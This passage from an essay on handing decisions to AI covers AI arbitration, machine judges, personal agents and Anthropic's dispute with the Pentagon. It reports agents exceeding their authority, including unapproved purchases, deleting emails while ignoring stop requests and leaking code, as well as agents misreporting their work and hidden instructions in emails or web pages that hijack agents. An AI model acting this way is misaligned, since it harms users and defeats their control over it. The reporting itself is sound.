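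He admits this may assume a mistaken idea of law. On what he calls the rote conception, law consists of clear rules that officials apply literally. On the deliberation conception, it is a continuing argument about what ambiguous rules mean and whether they fit a given case. The rote conception suits parking fines but not disputes about whether a police search was "reasonable".

MacIntosh thinks that crude machines could do more of this work than people expect. He imagines an interviewer rating a defendant's remorse from one to ten, and a machine that gives lighter sentences for higher scores. He suggests that we might find this adequate, and so discover that our idea of justice was never very precise. But the interviewer does the hardest part, which is judging remorse. Like Dawes's formula for Hodgkin's disease, the machine only combines what an expert has noticed. Defendants would also learn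 how to appear remorseful enough to get a high score.

His most important concession is that understanding the law includes knowing when to break it. In the 1850s some Northern juries refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape, although the law was clear. A machine that applied the Fugitive Slave Act flawlessly would have convicted them. MacIntosh concludes that a machine would need moral competence to play a full part in the law. But a government might choose to leave that competence out, because it could prefer courts that never refuse, just as it could prefer soldiers who never disobey. This objection gets stronger as machines get better at following instructions, because fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

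### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private form of judging in which two parties agree to let a neutral outsider settle their dispute, and courts enforce the result. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs such cases, launched a tool called the AI Arbitrator. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the tool was trained on decisions in its past construction cases and on examples labelled by experts.

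The tool now also covers commercial disputes. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes how a case proceeds. Both parties must opt in. They submit their documents, check the AI's summaries of their claims and comment on its account of the case. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews and edits the draft and issues the final version. The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft. The association's *AI Arbitration Explained* rules out cases with several parties, large sums or witnesses.

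The evidence that the tool works well is thin. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the association had predicted that it would cut cases from 60–75 days to 30–45, a saving of 40% to 50%. The association's website now gives a figure of 20% to 25%. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the tool had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Faster decisions would also not show that the awards are right.

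An arbitrator who wouldn't notice a mistake in the tool's draft has in effect delegated the case to it, even if the tool officially only advises. The parties can't check whether this has happened without seeing the draft, but the association could test its arbitrators by planting errors in test cases and publishing how many they catch.

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award because the sole arbitrator had relied on an AI tool that invented every legal citation in it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reads the ruling as allowing AI to assist an arbitrator but not to drive the decision. On that reading, the arbitrator was at fault for the delegation as well as for the false citations, which helped to reveal it. An arbitrator who handed a case to a system that cited real cases correctly would break the same rule but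 be much harder to catch.

California has gone further with a statute, signed in September 2026, that bars arbitrators from delegating "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). A draft that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed would also have barred them from trusting sources they couldn't verify and made them responsible for every aspect of an award. The final section on arbitrators leaves out both rules but keeps the ban on delegation, which suggests that legislators were concerned about more than invented citations.

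It is unclear whether the AI Arbitrator breaks this law. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR*, written while the bill was pending, said the bill would make the tool "virtually unusable". The association will presumably answer that its human arbitrators make every decision. But working out which issues matter and how to resolve them looks like part of deciding a case, even if someone else signs the award. The European court reasoned similarly when it held that SCHUFA's score was itself a decision. California may also be unable to impose the rule at all. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks federal arbitration law might override a state's categorical ban on AI.

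The law makes no exception for parties who want an AI arbitrator. Two builders arguing over a $20,000 invoice might both prefer a cheap, quick answer, and it is hard to argue that stopping them protects either one. French and Emirati law also require a human arbitrator, according to Mondaq's *AI as Arbitrator for Certain Low Value Construction Disputes at AAA-ICDR*. Legislatures could repeal these rules, so the obstacle for willing parties is institutional. But consent means less when a company writes the contract. The AAA-ICDR expects to expand into consumer and employment cases, where a worker may "agree" to an AI arbitrator by accepting a job.

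### Being right and being in charge

Consent matters because it is the source of an arbitrator's authority. A criminal court's authority can't be explained this way, since the defendant never agreed to it. The philosopher David Estlund, writing about democracy rather than AI, argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing the right answer doesn't entitle anyone to impose it. He would ask an expert who wants to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If two neighbours are arguing over a fence, a passing surveyor may know exactly where the boundary runs, but that doesn't give her the right to move the fence.

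Estlund thinks that political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that rule by experts fails because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A machine that everyone knew to be infallible would remove that disagreement. Accuracy alone still wouldn't give it authority, but the same is true of human judges, who get their authority from a constitution and a lawful appointment. A legislature could appoint a machine in the same way, so "what makes you boss?" is mostly an institutional objection. It is more than that where the law is vague, because then no one can know that the machine is infallible, and reasonable people could keep rejecting its judgement.

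In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson accept that human judges will be harder to defend on results as machines improve. They argue instead that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to judgement in turn. A juror who convicts someone of drunk driving could one day stand trial for it herself, and knowing this makes the verdict an act of self-government among equals. A machine can't go to prison, so it can't judge on these terms. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

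This passes all the sorting questions, so it is an in-principle objection. But human judges often don't meet the reversibility requirement either. A judge who is a citizen can order a foreigner's deportation without any risk of being deported, and a man can preside over a trial for a crime that only a pregnant woman could commit. Few people think these judges lack authority. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could say that the lack of reversibility makes such cases worse but not illegitimate. Their reason would then be pro tanto, and it might be outweighed if human judges wrongly imprisoned many more people than machines did.

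A defender of machines could also say that the roles remain reversible at a higher level, because the voters and legislators who adopt a robot judge would have to appear before it if someone accused them of a crime. But no person who shares that risk would decide their particular case. The disagreement, like the widow's question about who chose her husband, is about whether a person has to make each decision separately.

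Courts may also owe people a hearing. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), held that adjudication is distinctive because the affected person takes part by presenting evidence and arguments. Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant, and a flawless system could tell from bank records that the tenant must lose, without hearing from him. The tenant might still want to explain that he stopped paying because the heating had failed. A hearing wouldn't change the result if the system had already taken the heating into account. But he may think that someone who makes him leave his home should have to face him first, and an accurate decision doesn't meet that demand. A machine could let him speak and answer every point he made, and he might still object that nobody had listened.

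That complaint is strongest when a court convicts someone. The court is telling him that he has wronged the community, and it is plausible that members of the community should be the ones to tell him. The complaint is much weaker for a parking fine, which most people would happily let a machine cancel.

### A legal right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which the European court applied to SCHUFA's scores, comes closest to writing such a right into law. But its exceptions for contracts and explicit consent let a machine decide first. The person can then have a human intervene, give her side and contest the decision, so she has a right to human review afterwards. Where a law authorizes the automated decision instead, Article 22 doesn't specify which safeguards that law must include. Criminal courts fall under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

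California's new employment law also restricts AI without banning it. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), employers may no longer rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. They can still start with a machine's recommendation.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers several possible justifications for such rights, including greater accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. Human officials can be inaccurate, and they often decide without listening or explaining. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Roughly, a system is well calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time.

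Human review can be worth having even when it makes decisions less accurate overall. Suppose a system refuses 400 claims for disability benefit, 20 of them wrongly, and all 400 people ask for a human review. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, she will correct 18 of the 20 mistakes but also overturn 38 of the 380 correct refusals. The number of errors doubles from 20 to 40, but the number of people denied money they are entitled to falls from 20 to two. The review is worth having if wrongly refusing a disabled person is much worse than wrongly paying someone else.

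Huq's alternative doesn't answer every complaint either. In the example of groups A and B, a flag meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups, which is roughly what calibration requires, yet harmless people in group A still got more than twice as many flags as those in group B. His case against a *general* right to a human judge is stronger. Role reversal and the duty to hear someone might support a narrow right to a human judge before a prison sentence, which his argument allows.

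### Whether people feel that a machine court is fair

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested how much a better procedure could reduce resistance to machine judges. They gave ordinary people descriptions of legal cases and asked how fair the procedure was. The descriptions varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the person affected got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret.

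People rated the human judge as fairer. But a hearing and an interpretable decision both made the AI seem fairer, and an AI that offered them could score about as well as a human judge who did not. The gap closes only when a good machine procedure is compared with a poor human one. That comparison is still useful for a court with a long backlog, where a litigant may have to choose between a full hearing before a machine and a few hurried minutes with a judge.

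The human judge's advantage came mainly from participants' belief that she would reach a more accurate result and consider the case more thoroughly. Doubts about whether the person being judged could have his say, or whether the judge understood his point of view, mattered less. Much of the resistance was therefore in-practice, and a well-known record of accurate decisions might reduce it further. But the participants were reading about strangers, and someone facing prison might care more about whether a human was listening.

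People can also feel fairly treated when they aren't. Litigants might give excellent ratings to a program that seemed patient and sympathetic and let everyone speak, even if nothing they said could affect its decisions. A hearing before a machine would be genuine, at least in Fuller's sense, only if what someone said could change the outcome. That can be easier to check with a machine than with a human judge, who can't forget testimony she has heard. Officials could run many cases through the machine again without the litigants' testimony and count how many decisions changed.

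## AI agents that act for individuals

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. Nobody has to use one, whereas a defendant can't opt out of a court. Someone who uses an agent is handing over her own decisions, so she can't object that it has no authority over her, but she can still object that it makes mistakes, that nobody will pay for those mistakes, or that she should have made some of the decisions herself.

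Suppose Nadia, a bookkeeper who wants a new job, has an agent that sorts her email, does her household shopping and looks for vacancies.

### How an agent gets its authority

Nadia tells the agent to archive newsletters, reorder whatever runs out and apply for suitable jobs. She gives it access to her accounts, limits its spending to $100 a week, and requires it to ask her before sending an application.

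These controls aren't equally strong. Nadia's bank can block a $150 payment whatever her agent does, but an instruction works only if the agent follows it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials with built-in limits, which an agent can pass on but not widen. If Nadia's agent gets a second agent to compare prices, the second one can't spend more than the first could. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) recommends treating delegation as a contract that sets out purposes and constraints. It also recommends giving agents their own identities instead of letting them impersonate their users, so Nadia could see which emails the agent had sent.

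Nadia can use credentials to stop the agent from deleting email, but she can't use them to specify most of what she wants, such as what makes a job "suitable". For that, she depends on how the agent interprets her words.

### Agents that overstep

In February 2025 a Washington Post columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31, including delivery, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying anything.

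A year later Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but to do nothing until she approved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent apparently lost her instruction when it condensed the material to fit its working memory. It began deleting emails and ignored her messages to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it.

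In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents exceed their instructions. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of this and ran four models on every task in several set-ups. In one run, the user let the agent consult a developer forum about a programming error. The agent posted sensitive code there from the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

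Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best set-up to 26.6% for the worst. The rate in everyday use may be lower, since the tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong. But the researchers counted only the oversteps they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others.

Agents that were better at finishing tasks were no better at staying within their authority. Giving the models more time to reason only changed the overall rate from 19.3% to 19.1%. This is still an in-practice objection, but developers can't assume that general progress will resolve it.

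The paper's opening example is harder to classify. Emily's agent was only supposed to suggest emails to delete, but it deleted some itself. They were all promotions, so she lost nothing. Even if the agent had correctly predicted that she would agree, she could still object that it hadn't asked, just as a patient could object to a surgeon who correctly predicted her consent but operated without asking. The complaint is trivial for promotions but would be serious for a resignation letter. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an agent, found that the students objected to unauthorized actions rather than incorrect output.

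Agents also read web pages and emails written by strangers, which can contain instructions aimed at the agent. The agent may follow these as if they came from its user. With access to Nadia's email and card, it might then leak her messages or spend her money. In matched tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with hostile instructions and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures, such as a vague request. Attacks may still be at least as dangerous, because an attacker can aim for the most harmful action and keep trying.

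Users may not notice when an agent fails them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found 6,623 complaints in Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 about how agents had handled delegated tasks. Of these, 679 were about agents misreporting what they had done, another 276 were about agents taking serious steps without asking, and only 81 were about agents asking unnecessarily. In the researchers' survey of 73 experienced users, the failures that users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

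The share of complaints that were about agents ignoring instructions or departing from plans fell from 31% to 21% over the period, while the share about agents continuing to run without making progress, or wasting money, grew. These figures don't show whether failures became rarer overall, but they are consistent with models getting better at following instructions.

### Why a 27-hour horizon does not mean an agent is reliable

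Agents have become much more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI, report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). A model with a 27-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take skilled people 27 hours and fails the other half.

To see how far this is from reliability, let t be the time a task takes a person and h the model's horizon. METR's usual approach fits a curve of roughly this form:

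chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% whatever b is. b determines how quickly success improves on shorter tasks. A LessWrong post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes, so b is about 0.81. The right-hand column below assumes that a newer model has the same b.

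| Chance of success | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | About 5 hours |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | About 6 minutes |

The bottom row is only an illustration, because the real curve is less regular. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that errors in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the speed at which they double is much more certain.

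Real work can also be messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's internal data with estimates that extend METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. That is a large gain in about a year, but a client who accepted the agent's work without checking it would still usually get something worse than a professional would deliver.

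Neither measure distinguishes harmless failures, such as not finding Nadia a cheaper kettle, from harmful ones, such as telling her boss she is looking for another job. Even a very low error rate also adds up. If her agent handles 50 emails a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it will make about 18 mistakes a year. Whether that matters depends mostly on how many of them she can undo.

### How often people let agents act unapproved

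The best usage data come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for problems.

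Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. That figure can't show whether they read the requests, just as a banker's agreement with an excellent model can't show whether the banker checked its work. Programmers can often reverse a bad change to their code, so these figures are also weak evidence of how many people let an agent send email without approval.

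Approving every action uses up much of the time an agent is supposed to save. Nadia could instead let the agent archive messages freely but make it ask before deleting or sending any, which resembles what the students in *Assistant or Actor?* wanted. Zhang and colleagues found that agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. Asking may not explain the difference, since agents might ask on different kinds of tasks.

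Mitchell and colleagues (2025) go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control people give up, from a model that only processes text to an agent that writes and runs its own code without human checks. They argue that the risks to people rise at each step. In 1980, for example, American warning computers falsely reported a huge Soviet missile attack, and people avoided disaster by checking other sources.

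Most of the risks they list, such as false information, leaked data and hijacked accounts, come from unreliable systems, although their paper's title sounds like an objection in principle. A proven record of reliability would weaken the case against letting an agent do Nadia's shopping, but it would do less to settle who should control the most capable models, where the possible harm is far greater.

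### Who has to honour an agent's deals

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. When Moffatt claimed the discount, Air Canada refused to pay. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) understood the airline to argue that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812.

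*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's chatbot, not a customer's agent. By the same reasoning, though, if an airline is bound by its chatbot's promises, Nadia may well be bound by her agent's purchases. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If her agent orders a $90 chair she didn't want, she may have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

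The law is less clear when software makes an obviously absurd deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld trades in which one program had bought cryptocurrency from another at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the seller's programmer knew when he wrote the program. This test works for a program that follows fixed rules. But nobody who built or used Nadia's agent may have foreseen the chair, so a court would need another test.

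Shops and banks can object as well. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity, an AI company, to keep its shopping agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had given permission, but Amazon hadn't. The order was preliminary, and Perplexity appealed.

Google's payment protocol for agents can show what information each party to a disputed purchase received, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), but it doesn't help someone whose agent bought something she never approved. American law protects people against unauthorized bank transfers, but generally not against transfers made by someone they gave access to the account. It isn't settled whether that exception also covers giving access to software.

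The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets people claim compensation for destroyed personal data, but not for purely financial losses. Nadia might therefore get compensation if a defective agent deleted her private emails, but not if it bought the chair.

These objections are institutional. For example, a legislature could require the company behind an agent to refund purchases that fall outside the user's instructions. This rule would be easiest to enforce when the instructions were precise. If Nadia had asked only for "something comfortable for the study", the company could reasonably argue that the agent had obeyed her.

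### Matters it is better to decide oneself

Now suppose the agent never errs and the law has dealt with all of this. Nadia might still want to choose her own job. The philosopher Joseph Raz explained why this could be reasonable in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). He was writing about authorities such as governments, and held that a person has good reason to follow someone else's directives only if two conditions hold:

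1. She would act on the reasons that apply to her better by following the directives than by deciding for herself.
2. The matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for herself.

A perfect agent easily meets the first condition. The second, which Raz called the independence condition, doesn't depend on how good the agent is. Buying washing powder meets it, because Nadia only wants clean clothes at a fair price. Choosing friends probably doesn't, because someone who let an agent pick her friends would miss much of what friendship involves, even if she liked them all.

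Raz's condition requires a comparison, so the objection isn't absolute. If Nadia were about to lose her home, finding a good job quickly could matter more than finding it herself. In the first section's model, c would be close to zero for washing powder and much higher for her career. The condition doesn't determine how high, though, and people will disagree. Someone who works only for the money may not mind who chooses his job.

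Nadia could also say that she has decided for herself, because she chose the agent and can dismiss it. That is a fair reply if she leaves only the details of a plan to the agent, but it is weaker if she lets the agent choose the plan. Similarly, a man who lets his mother choose his career has made a decision, but he has avoided the more important decision of which career to pursue.

### When no option is best

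Another objection is that some of Nadia's choices may have no right answer for an agent to know. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) applies the philosopher Ruth Chang's work to a choice between life as a musician and life as an accountant. Suppose neither seems better. If they were equally good, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would settle the choice, but it may not. Chang calls such options "on a par". Kozlovski argues that people then have to commit themselves to one kind of life, and that when they do, "we are not detectives but authors". An agent that chose for them would take away their chance to make that commitment.

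In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) asks whether an AI agent could recognize a hard choice. Suppose Nadia has job offers from a bank and a charity. Many automated systems would score each offer on each of her aims, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results.

| | Pay (out of 10) | Interest (out of 10) | Total if pay counts for 40% | Total if pay counts for 50% | Total if pay counts for 60% |
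|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Charity | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

A system that gives pay a weight of exactly 50% finds a tie, which even the smallest pay rise at the bank would break. A system that only lists the options that no other option beats on every criterion would list both jobs, but it would also list both if Nadia were indifferent or clearly preferred one. Wang therefore concludes that systems built to find the best option can't identify hard choices.

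The paper also suggests a remedy: run several sets of weights and treat the choice as hard when their results disagree. The charity wins when pay has a weight of 40%, and the bank wins at 60%. If the bank's pay score rose from 9 to 9.2, the results would still disagree, as they should if the choice is hard. Both weightings would favor the bank only if its pay score rose above 11, which is beyond the top of the scale. Designers would still have to decide which weights are reasonable for Nadia.

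Wang admits that the argument may not apply directly to language models, which don't score options in this way, and Nadia's agent is probably built on one. Wang replies that no study has shown that language models can tell hard choices from ties or uncertainty, and doubts that training data could teach them to. But Nadia may not need the agent to understand the difference, as long as it tells her that the answer depends on what she cares about and leaves the choice to her. If so, failing to identify hard choices is an in-practice problem.

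The second problem in Wang's paper remains even if an agent identifies every hard choice. Someone who thinks hard about such a choice can come to prefer one option by changing her priorities, and so change who she is. An agent could toss a coin for Nadia, but that wouldn't change what she cares about. An agent that could rewrite its own aims might resolve the choice, but its aims could then diverge from hers.

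Some hard choices matter very little, such as Wang's example of a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, where picking at random is fine. Even if the agent chose her job, Nadia could accept it and commit herself to it later, as people do with jobs they got by luck, so delegating the choice would take away only one of her chances to shape her life.

Wang rejects a general rule that people must make every hard choice, because a driverless car can't stop to consult its passenger. A job search leaves plenty of time to consult the user. Nadia can easily keep the final choice for herself, but keeping the earlier choices is harder. If the agent reads 400 advertisements and shows her five, it may already have decided how much pay matters compared with interesting work. She could ask it to include some jobs that it would usually rank lower.

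### Losing skill and judgement

Nadia practises less as the agent gets better. Researchers have begun to measure what happens when people who have relied on AI have to work without it.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues (2025) | Colonoscopies done without AI, before and after four Polish centres introduced it | Doctors found growths that can become cancer in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after |
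| Bastani and colleagues (2025) | Turkish school students who practised maths with or without a chatbot | With the chatbot they did 48% better in practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it |
| Shen and Tamkin (2026) | 52 programmers learning a new tool with or without AI help | Those with AI scored 50% on a test of understanding, the others 67% |

The colonoscopy study is the only one of the three about experienced professionals losing a skill. It wasn't a randomized trial, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the fall. The other two are randomized experiments, but they show people failing to learn a skill rather than losing one. How people use AI also matters. In the maths study, a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers improved students' practice results even more and did no clear harm to their exam results.

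None of these studies tested whether better AI causes greater losses. It plausibly does, but designers can weaken the effect, as they did with the hints.

Some lost skills hardly matter. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* points out that few people still calculate with logarithm tables. Nadia may not miss writing cover letters, but she can't judge what the agent proposes unless she can tell whether a job suits her. The paper adds that each successful delegation can remove another chance to practise that judgement, so the loss builds up without any single decision looking like a mistake.

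Dependence also gives power to whoever runs the agent. If Nadia can no longer manage her affairs without it, the company can raise its price or favour employers who pay for her attention. A law that let her move her records and settings to a competitor would reduce that power but wouldn't restore her skills.

### Advisers and spouses

People have always delegated personal matters. They let accountants handle their taxes, recruiters find them jobs and spouses run the household budget, and few seem less free as a result. Anyone who thinks people must choose their own washing powder would have to object to these arrangements too.

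Delegating to other people has some of the same drawbacks, however. *On a Need-to-Know Basis* (Ward and Lynch, 2019) examines how couples divide responsibility for money. The partner in charge knew more about finance the longer the couple had been together, while the other partner fell behind. If the couple divorces or the partner in charge dies, the other may have to make important decisions with little practice. AI agents differ mostly in how many kinds of tasks they can take over. A person who relies on an accountant for her taxes still writes her own emails, but an agent can do both.

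Advisers and spouses also have obligations that software lacks. An accountant can lose her licence for secretly taking money from the companies she recommends. American law generally treats a computer program as a tool, so any duty of loyalty would have to fall on the company behind it, and a legislature could impose one. A spouse also has to live with the decision. When Nadia's husband helps choose the city they move to, they are making a life together, and better recommendations from an agent wouldn't replace that.

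But a recruiter doesn't share Nadia's life either, and she would probably object if he accepted a job in her name, even a good one. The arguments from Raz and from hard choices apply to him as much as to the agent. They are reasons for her to make certain decisions herself, whether the alternative is a person or an AI.

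## Limits set by companies and governments: temporary or permanent?

Nadia can choose which decisions to hand to her agent. Companies and governments also limit what AI may decide, and their limits apply to people who never chose them. Few of these limits have an end date, but you can usually tell how long a limit should last from the reason for it. A limit that exists because today's systems make too many mistakes should end once they are reliable enough. But if the concern is what people could do with a system that worked perfectly, the limit becomes more important as the system improves.

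### Anthropic's two refusals

American military and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by the company's chief executive, explains why Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

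He gave a different reason for each. He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. But he thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said that Anthropic had offered to help the department make them more reliable. Someone who thought it wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill would not make that offer, so this is an in-practice objection, which will no longer apply once the weapons are reliable enough. He also complained that proper guardrails don't exist yet. That objection is partly institutional, and new rules could meet it.

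Amodei did not specify how reliable a weapon would have to be. Without a threshold, Anthropic could keep raising the standard, or drop its objection when a contract was attractive enough. It could prevent both by naming a test in advance and having someone else run it. The test could be, for example, whether the weapon makes fewer unlawful attacks than trained soldiers in the same conditions. In September 2026 the company still said that AI was not yet reliable enough, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

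Amodei considers mass domestic surveillance, by contrast, "incompatible with democratic values." The American government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to build one such profile. Profiling 330 million Americans would take 3.3 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.65 million analysts. No government could hire that many people in secret, and some of them would refuse or talk to a journalist. Software that did the job well would remove both obstacles, and the objection gets stronger as the software improves, because software that did the job perfectly would be even worse for privacy.

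Part of the objection depends on current law. Amodei says that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up, and Congress could require a warrant for bought records. But if Congress expressly approved the surveillance instead, his appeal to democratic values would still apply. The objection is only partly about letting a machine decide, since a million analysts compiling the same files by hand would be just as objectionable, but AI matters because it makes the surveillance affordable.

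The two reasons were less separate in Anthropic's other statements. According to the court order, Amodei also warned the department by email that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better training could answer that objection, since it concerns errors. In a January essay, he discussed autonomous weapons alongside surveillance and called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Better accuracy would not remove the danger of an army that never disobeys, so this objection to autonomous weapons would not expire. If Anthropic still holds that objection, greater reliability would remove only one of its reasons for refusing.

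### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon mostly disputed Anthropic's right to set limits, not its reasons for them. At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. One of his deputies, Emil Michael, later said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception to a limit. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the department also said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing people from targeting decisions. The two sides may therefore have disagreed partly about what counts as "surveillance" or "autonomous".

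AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that officials who answer to the public, not profit-seeking companies, should set the terms of war. This argument resembles Estlund's question to the expert who wants to rule, "what makes you boss?", and Amodei had already conceded that the department makes military decisions. But the argument doesn't address the objection about reliability, because an accountable official can still buy a weapon that doesn't work. A manufacturer can warn about a product's limits without trying to command the army, as when a helicopter maker warns against flying in freezing rain.

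The argument is stronger against the refusal on surveillance, because elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide what democratic values require. Even so, a supplier can decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, and the customer can go elsewhere. Here the customer could do so easily, since OpenAI and xAI had agreed by late February to contracts that allowed all lawful purposes. Nolan reports, however, that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff he would push for the same two limits. A company's limit can stop having any effect as soon as a competitor accepts the work, even if the reason for the limit is a lasting one.

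The government did more than change supplier. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and courts have reached opposite conclusions about them.

In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under the first law and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She found that the company cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is running on the department's systems. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national-security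 work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, which accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". On this reading, a company that withholds a product until it is safe runs the same legal risk as one that withholds it permanently. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. A supplier that doubted its own product would then have a reason to keep quiet, and the department would lose a useful source of information about errors.

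On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A bipartisan group of former officials backed the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Without waiting for the case to end, the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

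### The treaty talks in Geneva
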